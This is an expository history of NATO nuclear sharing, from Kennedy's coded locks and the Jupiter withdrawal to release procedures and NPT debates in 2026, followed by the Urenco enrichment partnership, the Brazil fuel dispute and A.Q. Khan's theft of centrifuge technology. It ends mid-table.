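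The halt ended after less than a year. In March 1962 Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric argued against withholding warheads for aircraft and missiles that the United States had already promised to support, because this would be extremely disruptive to the alliance. Kennedy agreed on 6 April, but ordered urgent work on the new locks and required his own approval for any further increase. The United States also withheld four high-yield versions of bombs for allied aircraft, along with the information needed to use them. *White House Briefing For Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, May 1, 1962* (1962) records that Kennedy's officials explained the decision to Holifield and his senior colleagues on 1 May.

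That October Kennedy barred the armed forces from giving an ally secret data or nuclear-capable aircraft and missiles until he had approved the whole programme in principle. This made it harder for them to commit him gradually. According to his order, once one part of such a programme had begun, it was difficult not to finish the rest. An ally that had bought the aircraft and trained the pilots would expect the warheads.

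### What the coded lock did

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed without the right code. The committee had asked two weapons scientists, Harold Agnew and John Foster, to look into the idea in 1960. Kennedy ordered the locks for NATO's weapons in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, dated 6 June 1962, and attached a study by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner.

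Wiesner said that a lock could have four purposes, each harder to achieve than the last. It could stop a deranged individual from using a weapon, satisfy the legal and political requirements for American control, prevent American or allied troops from using the weapon without authority during a crisis or battle, or make the weapon useless to a group or foreign government that seized it. He thought the available equipment would probably be decisive against a deranged individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. Making a seized weapon useless would require further development.

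He gave Kennedy five options:

| Weapons that would get locks | Estimated completion | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter missile warheads, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| All weapons for allied forces, except British forces in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| All weapons for allied forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| The same, plus weapons for American forces under NATO, except those in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
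| The same, plus weapons for American forces in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters | August 1964 | About $23 million |

Kennedy chose the last and widest option. The first would have covered the weapons that most worried Congress, for an eighth of the price. But allies might have been insulted if only their weapons had locks, and the troops Wiesner worried about included Americans. Kennedy still told the Defense Secretary to consult the Secretary of State before scheduling the work, because assigning some weapons to American forces and others to allies created political problems.

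Much of the resistance came from the American military, which feared losing its independence and worried that a faulty lock would disable a weapon when it was needed. Wiesner replied that the equipment was simple and that, by general agreement, it would not make the weapons less reliable. His answer on delay was weaker. A locked weapon would not work if the code failed to arrive from a higher headquarters, so NATO needed dependable communications, which the inspection had found it lacked. Wiesner argued that any real control already required a way to send the order to fire, and that the code could be sent the same way.

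He also pointed out that commanders could keep the code at any level. If they gave it to the American custodian next to the weapon, the weapon would be as ready for use as before, but control would be no tighter. If they kept it at a distant headquarters, an ally could have the bomb, the aircraft and the pilot and still be unable to use the bomb. American guards stayed at the bases, but a code held at headquarters gave Washington a second veto that did not depend on them.

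The locks gave the host countries no new power, because the hosts had no codes of their own. As before, they could veto the use of a bomb by refusing to let their pilots fly. Once the Americans had sent the code and released the bomb, the ally's crew controlled it.

In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the coded locks top priority, but in 1974 the American defense secretary still found tactical nuclear weapons without them. Equipping those weapons took about two more years.

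Meanwhile, the number of American tactical nuclear weapons in Western Europe grew by about 60 percent from 1961 to the end of 1963. A plan updated in January 1964 would have almost tripled the number for allied forces. Better control probably made it easier for Washington to send more, though the allies' purchases of aircraft and missiles would have pushed the number up anyway. In June 1964 President Johnson approved a larger deployment but noted the growth "with concern".

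### The Jupiters in Italy and Turkey

The United States deployed 45 Jupiters, land-based missiles of the same generation as Thor, with 30 in Italy and 15 in Turkey. As with Thor, a launch needed one key from an American officer and one from an officer of the host country, so the host's veto depended on a single key. The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) comments that American custody then "hung by the thin thread" of one key.

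In early 1961, before the launch sites were built, Holifield's group had already advised against the Turkish missiles, but the deployment went ahead. The group considered the sites vulnerable and Turkey politically unstable, and suggested covering the same targets with Polaris submarines. Holifield had visited a Jupiter base in Italy and thought it highly vulnerable too.

In October 1962 the Jupiters became part of the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis. Attorney General Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the missiles in Turkey would be gone in four or five months. The United States also promised not to invade Cuba, and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from the island. They did not discuss the missiles in Italy, but according to the National Security Archive (2023), Washington also had to remove those to make the Turkish withdrawal less conspicuous.

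Neither host government had agreed to the bargain, and Washington kept it secret from both. American officials presented the withdrawal as "modernization" of NATO's nuclear forces, with Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean replacing the vulnerable missiles. They also kept the bargain secret from some of their colleagues. John McNaughton, who was in charge of removing the missiles, maintained years later that the withdrawal had nothing to do with the crisis. Defense Secretary McNamara had given him the job and told him not to ask why.

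The hosts objected mostly because they had treated the missiles as a sign that the United States would defend them. The Turkish defence minister, İlhami Sancar, worried about Turkish confidence in the United States, and the Italian defence minister, Giulio Andreotti, saw a "graphic step backward" for Italy's part in nuclear deterrence. Some officials in Rome also minded losing a key. An unsigned Italian review said that the country would lose the special status it had gained by accepting the missiles. It proposed using the change to try out shared submarines, which would have American and Italian crews and need both governments' consent before any launch.

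Turkey's foreign minister, Feridun Erkin, also wanted "bilateral control of the new weapon" and thought this implied mixed crews. Sancar asked for a Turkish military presence on the submarines, and for nuclear weapons for Turkey's F-100 aircraft before the Jupiters left. The United States refused to put Turkish crews on the submarines.

Prime Minister Fanfani accepted the change when he met Kennedy in January 1963, and Italy received modern Sergeant missiles in place of its old Corporals. Turkey took longer. Its foreign minister admitted that the armed forces had the final word, and they were reluctant. State Department officials feared that Turkish officers would delay the removal or hold up approval in parliament. McNamara sent General Robert Wood to negotiate with them from 10 to 13 March. The United States reversed planned cuts in military aid, promised early delivery of F-104 fighter-bombers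 and agreed that a Polaris submarine would visit Izmir. Turkish and Italian officers at NATO headquarters would also help choose targets for the Polaris missiles.

Work on removing the missiles began in Italy on 1 April and in Turkey on 15 April, the day after the submarine *Sam Houston* arrived at Izmir. The last missile in Turkey was taken down on 24 April, a little under six months after the promise to Dobrynin. Norstad, who was leaving his command, had opposed the withdrawal because it would leave targets uncovered and remove the missiles' psychological effect.

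The second key had allowed an Italian or Turkish officer to refuse to launch a missile, but it did not oblige the United States to keep the missiles there or to replace them with weapons that also had a second key. The hosts had bargaining power mostly because American crews needed access to Italian and Turkish bases and Washington wanted to avoid a public quarrel that might have revealed the deal. Turkey used this power well and got more aid, but even Turkey could not get joint control of the new weapon. After April 1963 the President could launch the submarines' missiles without asking either government.

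The hosts may have been no less safe with submarines in place of the Jupiters, which were obsolete and an obvious target, because a submarine at sea was very hard to find. A government that wanted protection more than a say in launching could reasonably have preferred the submarines. But Washington made the choice before consulting either host.

Turkish leaders learned of the bargain during 1963, according to a 1970 speech to parliament by İsmet İnönü, who had been prime minister at the time. Nobody has established how they found out. American officials denied it for years, and Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's speechwriter, admitted only in 1989 that he had altered Robert Kennedy's memoir to conceal the bargain.

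## NATO nuclear sharing since 1963

### The Multilateral Force

In early 1963, Turkish and Italian officials asked for a share in the submarines that were replacing their Jupiter missiles. The United States was already offering its allies a separate, jointly owned fleet. The Eisenhower administration had suggested in December 1960 that NATO members buy Polaris missiles and own them jointly. Under Kennedy, the State Department developed this into a detailed plan called the Multilateral Force. The plan soon switched from submarines to surface ships, partly because the US Navy did not want foreign sailors near its reactors.

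The fleet was to have 25 ships with eight Polaris missiles each, at a cost of about $5 billion over ten years. The participating states would jointly own the ships, missiles and warheads in proportion to what they paid, and no state would pay more than about 40 percent of the cost. Every ship would carry sailors from at least three countries, so that no government could take a ship for its own use.

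A board of the participating governments would decide whether to fire. The American proposal of 1963 required the main contributors to agree unanimously, which gave each of them, including the United States, a veto. Some American officials hinted that Washington might give up its veto if Western Europe ever united politically, but nobody made a firm offer.

West Germany was ready to pay about as much as the United States. It would have received a large ownership share and a veto over firing 200 missiles, but not the power to fire any itself. The United States would have kept a much larger arsenal that it could fire without asking the board. It was unclear what the allies would gain for their money beyond the status of ownership.

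Mixed crews worked well enough when sailors from seven navies served together on an American destroyer, the *Claude V. Ricketts*, in 1964 and 1965. The trouble was that only West Germany was keen on the Multilateral Force. France refused to take part. Harold Wilson's Labour government, elected in October 1964, proposed a different force built around British bombers and submarines. Congress would have had to change the Atomic Energy Act, which barred foreign ownership of American warheads, and many members did not want to. The Soviet Union objected to any scheme that gave West Germans a part in owning nuclear weapons, and made this an obstacle to a non-proliferation treaty. In December 1964 President Johnson told his officials to stop pressing the allies, and the plan faded over the next two years.

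### The Nuclear Planning Group and the promise to consult

Defense Secretary McNamara offered the allies information and discussion instead of hardware. In December 1966 NATO set up the Nuclear Planning Group, in which defence ministers discuss nuclear policy, plans and deployments. It began with seven members and now includes every ally except France.

For most of its history the group gave nobody a veto. *A Nuclear Veto?*, Majnemer's study of who could stop the use of American weapons in Europe, describes the Cold War commitment as a promise to consult the allies if time and circumstances permitted. The United States would judge whether they did. In 1968 the allies agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the host country and of the country supplying the aircraft or missile, but did not define how much weight that was.

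Some hosts got firmer promises in bilateral agreements. Italy's 1962 agreement allowed the use of American weapons stored there "only in agreement with the Governments of Italy and the United States". But it added that the governments would agree in light of the circumstances at the time, an escape clause much like the one Britain had accepted for the American air bases. Of the weapons in Italy, only the Jupiters had a second key to enforce the promise.

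In Canada the opposition leader, Lester Pearson, told voters in 1963 that an American finger would be on the trigger but a Canadian one on the safety catch. As prime minister he obtained an agreement that both governments would have to authorise any use, over the objections of the Canadian military. The weapons were for shooting down Soviet bombers, and the officers thought that two keys made little sense once the bombers were overhead. In 1965 the two governments listed emergencies in which the commander of the joint air defences could use the weapons without Canadian approval. The list included a Soviet attack on North America and covered the emergencies for which Canada had the weapons.

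NATO's public position is now much stronger than a promise to consult. According to its 2022 factsheet on nuclear sharing, a nuclear mission needs the "explicit political approval" of the Nuclear Planning Group as well as authorisation from the US President and the British Prime Minister. The group works by consensus, so in principle any member can block a NATO mission. But the rule covers only missions under NATO's name. The President can still use American weapons on his own authority, and Majnemer concludes that allies without bombs on their soil have few practical means of stopping him.

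### Bombs, bases and aircraft in 2026

The United States kept more than 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe around 1970. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates that 100 to 120 remained in January 2026. All are B61-12s, guided bombs that replaced the older B61s in Europe by early 2025. Their explosive yield can be set between 0.3 and 50 kilotons, compared with about 15 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb.

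| Base | Aircraft assigned to carry the bombs | Who flies them |
|---|---|---|
| Kleine Brogel, Belgium | F-16 | Belgium |
| Büchel, Germany | Tornado | Germany |
| Volkel, Netherlands | F-35A | Netherlands |
| Ghedi, Italy | Tornado, with F-35A to follow | Italy |
| Aviano, Italy | F-16 | United States |
| Incirlik, Turkey | None based there | United States, in a crisis |
| Lakenheath, Britain | F-15E and F-35A | United States |

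Nobody outside the governments knows whether there are nuclear bombs at Lakenheath. Kristensen and Korda list Britain as a possible location and report that the Americans spent 2025 upgrading the vaults there. In *FT article on expanding NATO nuclear sharing*, the nuclear policy blogger walberque (2026) treats the bombs' arrival as established.

Sources also differ on Turkey's role. Kristensen and Korda count Turkey, like Greece, as a contingency participant, while Walberque writes that Turkey gave up its nuclear flying role in 1995. Either way, Turkish pilots are not assigned to the 20 to 30 bombs at Incirlik.

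In June 2025 the British government announced that it would buy 12 F-35As, base them at RAF Marham and join NATO's nuclear mission, starting in the early 2030s. RAF aircraft have had no nuclear role since 1998. British crews would again train to carry bombs that an American president has to release, as they did under Project E more than sixty years ago.

### How a bomb would be released today

Suppose Russia has used a small nuclear weapon against NATO troops, and the allies are considering a reply with one bomb from Volkel.

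1. The Nuclear Planning Group meets, in person or by secure link. Any member can withhold its approval, including a country that has no bombs and would supply no aircraft.
2. The President authorises the use of the bomb, as does the British Prime Minister. The President can refuse even if every ally is begging him to agree.
3. The order reaches the American squadron that guards the bombs at Volkel. Its members open a vault in the floor of an aircraft shelter and enter the code that unlocks the weapon. No Dutch officer has the code.
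4. The crews move the bomb to a Dutch F-35A and attach it, with the Americans keeping custody until release. The Dutch government can still refuse the use of its aircraft and base.
5. A Dutch pilot takes off and drops the bomb. The American guards stay on the ground, so from this point Washington depends on the pilot following orders.

| Party | Can it stop this mission? | Can it carry out the mission alone? |
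|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, by not releasing the bomb | No, it needs the Dutch aircraft and pilot |
| Netherlands | Yes, by grounding its aircraft | No, it cannot unlock the bomb |
| Other members of the group | On paper | No |

Several other allies, including Poland, Denmark and the Czech Republic, have agreed to support a nuclear mission with conventional aircraft that would refuel the bombers, scout ahead or attack air defences. They could withhold this help, which would make the mission more dangerous but not impossible.

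NATO practises parts of the sequence every autumn in an exercise called Steadfast Noon. The Brussels Times' *NATO launches nuclear deterrence drill as tensions rise globally* (2026) reports that this year's exercise is in Italy and involves 17 nations but no live weapons. Military experts quoted in the Romanian news report *NATO începe manevrele nucleare anuale Steadfast Noon în Italia. Participă si România* (Antena 3, 2026) believe that crews rehearse moving bombs from the vaults to the aircraft and mounting them. The scenario is secret, so outsiders can't tell how seriously the governments practise the political steps, which are the most likely to go wrong.

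If the Dutch refused to take part, their aircraft would not fly, but the United States might still be able to use the bomb. It could withhold the bomb from the Dutch and fly in its own aircraft to use it or take it elsewhere. It could also turn to Aviano, where the bombs and aircraft are American. The host country could close its airspace or block the runway, but Majnemer thinks it is unclear whether any host would go that far against the United States.

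The United States also has low-yield weapons that are not based on allied territory. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it has about 25 submarine warheads with a yield of 8 kilotons, and think that each submarine on patrol carries one or two missiles armed with them. A host country can veto the use of only the weapons it hosts, so a President could carry out a limited strike with the submarine warheads instead.

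### The reports of new hosts

On 2 June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the United States was discussing nuclear deployments in more NATO countries. According to sources cited in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea's account of the story, *Ευρώπη σε νέα εποχή αποτροπής* (2026), Washington wanted to show that its nuclear guarantee would hold while it withdrew troops and conventional weapons. Poland and the Baltic states were interested in hosting. The talks were confidential and might change nothing, and a source said no agreement was imminent (Höller, 2026, *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says*).

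Walberque thinks the headline is misleading. A new permanent host would need the same cooperation and stockpile agreements as the first hosts. Certifying more allied F-35As to carry the bombs, or preparing more airfields to receive them in a crisis, would be far simpler. He guessed that the allies would approve a list of such options at their Ankara summit in July.

The summit does not seem to have announced any new hosts. In the passages quoted in Interfax-Ukraine's *NATO allies reaffirm commitment to Article 5 of Washington Treaty*, the leaders said only that their defence rested on "an appropriate mix of nuclear, conventional, and missile defence capabilities". In August China Military Online's *NATO may accelerate forward deployment of nuclear forces* (2026), a hostile account, still put the bombs at six bases in five countries, though its publisher had every reason to report a new deployment.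 The British purchase is the only definite addition, but the allies may have agreed on aircraft or airfields in private.

France is separately exploring with several allies, including Poland, whether to move parts of its nuclear force to their territory temporarily. French weapons are outside the Nuclear Planning Group, so a country that accepted them would depend on the French president rather than the American one.

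### Does sharing break the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", and Article II forbids the non-nuclear parties to receive them. The ban on transfers covers alliances as well as states, so it would have ruled out the Multilateral Force, whose members were to own the warheads together.

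In 1967 the United States told its allies that it read the draft treaty as permitting the arrangements that remained, and it published this reading in 1968, when the treaty went to the Senate. On this reading, the treaty covers bombs and warheads but not the aircraft that carry them, and storing American bombs in an allied country transfers nothing as long as Americans control them. A transfer would happen only after a decision to go to war, "at which time the treaty would no longer be controlling". American negotiators had shown this reading to the Soviet Union, which signed the treaty without publicly contesting it. NATO still holds that the arrangements comply fully, and says that the allies share a mission and the decisions about it but not the weapons.

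Critics, including many non-aligned states, reply that the treaty contains no exception for war. They argue that a treaty meant to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons would make little sense if it stopped applying when someone wanted to use them, and the parties' 1985 review conference referred to preventing proliferation "under any circumstances". They also point out that the articles ban indirect transfers of control, and that an air force with the right aircraft, trained pilots and a bomb in a vault under the shelter floor lacks only a code and an order. Finally, they argue that an interpretation agreed among allies does not bind other countries, though most parties joined after the American interpretation was public, which weakens this argument.

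The peacetime arrangement fits the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty fairly well, and better than it did when the treaty was drafted. Allied aircraft no longer stand on alert with American bombs attached, and the locks would make a bomb hard to use if an ally seized it. The wartime step is much harder to defend, because giving a bomb to a Dutch pilot to drop is a transfer in any ordinary sense of the word, and it is lawful only if war suspends the treaty. No court has ruled on this question, and the treaty did not create a body that could rule on it.

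Russia now sides with the critics. Its foreign ministry has warned that NATO's nuclear missions undermine the non-proliferation regime, according to *Атомный призыв*, an article in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia* (Fenin, 2026). Russia has meanwhile copied the practice. Belarus's president claimed in December 2024 that his country held dozens of Russian nuclear weapons, although Kristensen and Korda found no conclusive public evidence of warheads there by January 2026. This makes Russia's complaint hard to take at face value, but it does not weaken the legal argument.

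### Do more participants weaken deterrence?

*Who Holds the Keys?*, a 2026 article in the journal *Insight Turkey*, argues that NATO's nuclear deterrent has become less credible as more states share in it. States that deter together must reconcile their preferences, coordinate and carry out what they agreed, and each task gets harder with more members. On this account, the original dual-key arrangements avoided the problem because only two governments had to agree. NATO's eastward enlargement brought in members who feared Russia far more than the existing host countries did. That broke the consensus for withdrawing the remaining bombs, and an arrangement between pairs of governments gradually became a matter for the whole alliance. The article contends that Putin exploited this weakness with his nuclear threats in 2022, when the allies at first refused to send Ukraine tanks, long-range missiles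 and fighter jets.

The Ukrainian example shows little about nuclear sharing. Ukraine is not a member of NATO, and national governments decided what to send it. The United States also held back its own missiles, though it needs nobody's permission to supply them. Fear of escalation explains this, so voting difficulties need not be the cause.

Majnemer's account of public opinion provides better evidence. In a survey after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, majorities in Germany and the Netherlands opposed using nuclear weapons even in reply to a Russian nuclear strike. Both countries host nuclear bombs, and neither is on NATO's front line any longer. Their governments would find it hard to approve a strike. But both were founding or early members of the sharing arrangement, while the newer allies in the east worry more that the threat will look empty. Expelling the newer allies from the Nuclear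 Planning Group would therefore not remove the members most likely to object.

The effect of an extra participant also depends on whether the mission needs its approval or could use its aircraft. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five allies has an 80 percent chance of agreeing to a strike, independently of the others. If all five must agree, the strike goes ahead about 33 percent of the time. If any one of them can supply the aircraft, at least one will be willing more than 99.9 percent of the time. Real allies influence one another, so the gap would be smaller. Enlargement has increased the number of governments that must approve. Poland already has a seat in the group, so certifying its F-35As would increase only the number that could deliver the weapons.

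The practical argument for wider participation is that it would help NATO's nuclear force in Europe survive an attack. Walberque points out that Russia could destroy all the American bombs in Europe, and the aircraft meant to carry them, by striking seven bases. He wants to spread the aircraft across many airfields early in a crisis, and calculates that certifying every allied F-35A would give NATO 600 to 650 of them, compared with 213 for Britain and the four current delivery countries. He counts Belgium twice, and the correct figure is nearer 570 to 600. Most of these aircraft would carry no nuclear weapons, since each F-35A takes two B61-12s and there are at most 120 of the bombs in Europe, enough for 60 full loads. The benefit would be that Russia would not know which airfields had the nuclear-armed aircraft.

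A more believable threat may not reassure allies. Majnemer cites research in South Korea by the political scientist Lauren Sukin, who found that greater faith in the American nuclear commitment could increase support for a South Korean bomb, because people feared that Washington would use its weapons against their wishes. For the same reason, a NATO government might want the enemy to believe that the bombs would be used, while its own voters believe that it could veto their use. During the Cold War, the alliance managed this by keeping the procedure for using the weapons vague.

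### What the allies get

Allies do not need to host bombs to have a seat in the Nuclear Planning Group. Hosts whose own aircraft would deliver the bombs get a veto over the use of those aircraft, a closer part in planning, and the "special weight" promised in 1968. They also get an American garrison that would be in danger from the first day of a war, which many of them value more than the bombs. In return they accept that their air bases are targets. An enemy considering a first strike on those bases would take the host's reluctance to use the bombs into account only if it thought the host could prevent their use.

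NATO also claims that sharing helps prevent proliferation in Europe, because allies with a part in the American deterrent have less reason to build their own nuclear weapons. This is plausible for West Germany in the 1960s, though the American security guarantee might have been enough without bombs on German soil.

Turkey has a weaker position than host countries whose own pilots would deliver the bombs, because it has no pilots assigned to the bombs at Incirlik that it could ground. But the United States is not allowed to keep combat aircraft there permanently, so it would have to fly some in or move the bombs out before it could use them. Turkey's influence over the bombs therefore depends on controlling access to its airspace and the runway, much as it did when the Jupiter missiles left.

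## Urenco and the Treaty of Almelo

In the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to enrich uranium together. Each government had an equal vote, and each country was entitled to an equal share of Urenco, the company that ran the plants. This arrangement was more equal than the one for American nuclear bombs, which NATO allies trained to drop but never owned.

### What a gas centrifuge does

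Natural uranium contains about 7 atoms of uranium-235 in every 1,000, and nearly all the rest are uranium-238. Most power stations need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and a uranium bomb needs about 90 percent. A gas centrifuge raises the proportion by spinning a thin cylinder of uranium gas at very high speed. The heavier uranium-238 molecules move towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine makes only a small difference, so a plant passes the richer gas through a long series of them, called a cascade.

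The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material, which only needs more passes. Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium and keeps all 7 atoms of uranium-235. To reach 4 percent, it has to remove about 825 atoms of uranium-238. To get from 4 to 90 percent, it has to remove only about 167 more. A plant that makes reactor fuel has therefore already done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb. Centrifuges also use far less electricity than gaseous diffusion, the method the United States then relied on, and fit into much smaller buildings. This put enrichment within reach of medium-sized countries and made it easier to hide.

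### Why the three countries pooled their work

Until 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union had a near-monopoly on enrichment, according to *Urenco 1970‒2020*, a summary by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch anti-nuclear archive. The three governments expected the number of nuclear power stations in Europe to grow rapidly, and these would have had to buy most of their fuel from the Americans. On the same day as the main treaty, the three signed the *Interim Agreement on security procedures and classification* (Tractatenblad, 1970), in which they said that Western Europe "should possess a substantial capacity" of its own.

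Each country had already developed centrifuges. If they had continued separately, they would have paid for the same research three times and then competed for customers with one another and with the Americans.

A wish to supervise West Germany was probably part of the bargain, though the treaty does not mention it. An enrichment plant under Bonn's sole control would have alarmed the Soviet Union much as the Multilateral Force had. In a joint company, Britain and the Netherlands would have to approve the site of every major plant. In 1978, West German businessmen were still hoping to start building one on German soil. In return, West Germany gained a share in the technology that it could defend to its neighbours.

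### What the treaty provides

The governments signed the treaty on 4 March 1970 in the Dutch town of Almelo, and it came into force on 19 July 1971. The full text is in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971).

Article II set up a Joint Committee with one representative from each government, and all its decisions must be unanimous. The committee must approve any export of equipment or enriched uranium from the three countries, any transfer of the technology to outsiders, the sites of major plants and any change in the company's ownership. It also decides questions about secrecy and safeguards, and the company must carry out its directives.

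| Action | Can one government do it alone? | Can one government stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Export enriched uranium or centrifuges | No | Yes |
| License the technology to an outsider | No | Yes |
| Issue a directive to the company | No | Yes |
| Vet staff and guard secrets in its own country | Yes | Not in a partner's country |

The unanimity rule works well against exports, because any one of the three governments can block them, but it makes poor security hard to correct. Two governments that thought security at a plant was too lax could not order the company to tighten it without the consent of the third, which might be the government responsible.

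Under Article III, no government may use the centrifuge process commercially, or help anyone else to, except through the partnership. A government that wants to start a new commercial research programme must first offer it to the joint company, and can go ahead only if the company does not accept within four months. It must then offer the company the results. These rules made it harder for a partner to develop a better machine privately and leave with it.

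Article III covers only commercial use, and Article VI deals with weapons. The three governments promise that nothing from the partnership will help any non-nuclear-weapon state to get nuclear weapons. The treaty defines such a state as one that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, whether or not it is a party to the treaty. The promise therefore rules out helping the Netherlands or West Germany, but not Britain, which had tested its first bomb in 1952. The governments also promise that the joint company will not produce weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons, including Britain's.

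Britain was thus free to run a separate military centrifuge programme. However, Article IV bars each government from using information from its partners for purposes outside the collaboration, so such a programme could not have drawn on Dutch or German work without those governments' agreement.

Article VII provides for safeguards, the inspections and accounts meant to show that nobody has diverted uranium to weapons. They rely on the system run by Euratom, the European atomic energy body, on British government measures, and on any agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The governments also consult and exchange visits to make sure the procedures work. These checks are designed to track uranium and equipment, so they would not catch somebody copying a drawing.

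The treaty also makes it hard to leave. A government could not give notice until July 1981, when the treaty had been in force for ten years, and then had to wait another year. The promises on secrecy and weapons would continue after it left, until the parties agreed on replacements.

### Votes and shares

The British, Dutch and German governments each have a veto in the Joint Committee, regardless of who owns Urenco. According to Urenco's *Governance*, the British and Dutch governments each own a third of the shares, and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, own the last third between them. The German government owns no shares. Urenco's board runs the business, and the Joint Committee takes no part in daily operations.

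In 2013 the British government and the two German utilities wanted to sell their shares, and the Dutch government agreed to sell too. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, argued that a sale was unlikely to help anyone acquire nuclear weapons, because the governments, not the shareholders, are responsible for protecting the technology. The Dutch government was more cautious and wanted the three governments to keep the right to approve shareholders, to take away their voting rights, and to dismiss directors who exposed the company to security risks. Other shareholders and potential buyers told the Dutch that nobody would want to buy on those terms.

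Urenco still has the same owners. The Dutch could insist on their conditions because a sale needed the Joint Committee's unanimous approval. Those conditions suggest that ownership matters more than Hibbs and Rengifo allowed, since shareholders influence who runs the company, and its managers handle security every day.

### The dispute over Brazil

The first serious test of the Dutch veto came over Urenco's contracts to fuel Angra II and Angra III, two reactors that Brazil was buying from West Germany. Deliveries were due to start in 1981. Brazil had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Dutch worried mainly that a reprocessing plant could extract plutonium for bombs from the spent fuel. They wanted firm rules on how Brazil would store the plutonium.

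The CIA's *The National Intelligence Daily* (1978), a secret briefing for senior American officials, describes the dispute as it stood that February. In December 1977 the Dutch government had accepted weaker terms than it wanted. Brazil would store the plutonium under IAEA rules if these existed by 1985, and under an ad hoc arrangement if they did not. The Dutch parliament rejected these terms and demanded that Brazil agree to firmer storage rules by 1981 and that any new Urenco customer accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. In the same week, however, it approved enlarging the Almelo plant, which Britain and West Germany badly wanted.

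The uranium could not lawfully leave any of the three countries without Dutch consent, but Dutch officials thought they had little leverage because their partners were willing to supply Brazil anyway. If the Dutch had refused to enlarge the Almelo plant, the partners could have claimed enormous damages. Some West German businessmen were disappointed when the Dutch parliament approved the expansion, because a refusal would have given them an excuse to push the Dutch out and build their own plant at Gronau. The CIA expected Britain and West Germany to supply Brazil by themselves if the Dutch kept objecting, even if this destroyed the consortium.

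In London, a member of parliament asked the energy secretary, Tony Benn, whether Britain would use its own veto. Benn replied that there was "no need for a veto" because the safeguards were adequate, according to Hansard (1978). Talks among the three governments and Brazil were still going on in May.

The negotiations over supplying enriched uranium to Brazil ended on 1 September 1978 with an exchange of notes between the Dutch ambassador and the Brazilian foreign minister, published in the Dutch treaty gazette, the Tractatenblad, as *Briefwisseling inzake de levering van verrijkt uranium aan Brazilië* (1978). Brazil and the three Urenco governments promised to work for an IAEA scheme to store plutonium. If no scheme existed by the time the fuel was ready for reprocessing, Brazil would store the plutonium under an arrangement agreed by all four governments. That arrangement would follow an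 article of the IAEA's statute that lets the agency require countries to deposit surplus plutonium with it.

Most of this was not new. A British minister's answer in Hansard's *Brazil Uranium Supplies* shows that Brazil had accepted the same fallback, based on the same article, in January. The Dutch mainly added a timetable, which the ambassador read out as an "interpretative statement" when he exchanged the notes. If no IAEA scheme existed at least two years before reprocessing was due, the four governments would start to set up their own, and one of the two schemes would be ready in time. The ambassador said only that he took Brazil to share this view, and Brazil did not mention it in its reply.

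The notes also gave West Germany, not the Netherlands, the right to refuse if Brazil wanted to send the material to another country. The Dutch would receive copies of the notifications. The agreement did not need approval from the Dutch parliament, which had caused the delay.

The Dutch objection held up the final terms for most of a year and produced a clearer commitment on timing, but it did not stop the sale or get a storage scheme in place before deliveries. The value of the timetable is hard to judge, because Angra II did not start up until 2000 and Brazil has never reprocessed power-station fuel on a commercial scale. The veto was a legal right with no physical barrier to enforce it. Britain had its own enrichment plant at Capenhurst, and West Germany could build one. A partner that insisted on its veto risked losing its place in the company, and it held the veto only because it had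 that place.

### The Khan leak

By the time the governments were arguing about Brazil, the technology had already reached Pakistan. In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, started work at FDO, an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam. FDO was a subcontractor to Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland, the Dutch partner in Urenco, so Khan never worked directly for Urenco. He went to Pakistan on leave at the end of 1975 and did not come back.

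The Dutch government maintained for many years that Khan had taken only outdated designs. In 2005 a Dutch radio programme obtained the secret official report on the affair and found that officials had known otherwise since 1979. According to VPRO's *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe* (2005), the report concluded that Khan had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge at FDO. This probably included how to manufacture the 4M, the most advanced Dutch centrifuge of the time.

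Khan got some of this by offering to help. FDO needed its manufacturing reports translated into English, and Khan suggested that his wife do it. He took classified reports home for her. A handwritten list of his assignments, attached to the official report, includes translating reports on the 4M from 1975 onwards. He also did metallurgical work for that machine and for the pipes that connect centrifuges in a cascade. The report itself states only that Khan could have seen the 4M drawings. VPRO treats it as certain that he acquired the technology. The list makes this very likely but does not show which documents he copied.

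Khan also spent a short time as a translator at the Almelo plant. The Labour MP Tam Dalyell told the Commons (Hansard, 1979) that the most valuable thing Khan learned may have been where to buy parts, since Pakistan could not make many of them.

### Warnings that did not stop him

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, became suspicious of Khan while working with him. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), an inquiry into how the authorities treated Veerman, established what he reported and to whom.

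| When | What Veerman did | Who heard it |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Telephoned twice, anonymously, about a foreign colleague | A director's secretary at FDO's parent company |
| 1976 | Remarked that a foreign colleague was seeing material for which he himself had needed vetting | His supervisor, who was on good terms with Khan |
| September 1976 | Set out his suspicions in detail | Managers of the parent company and an officer of the BVD, the Dutch security service |
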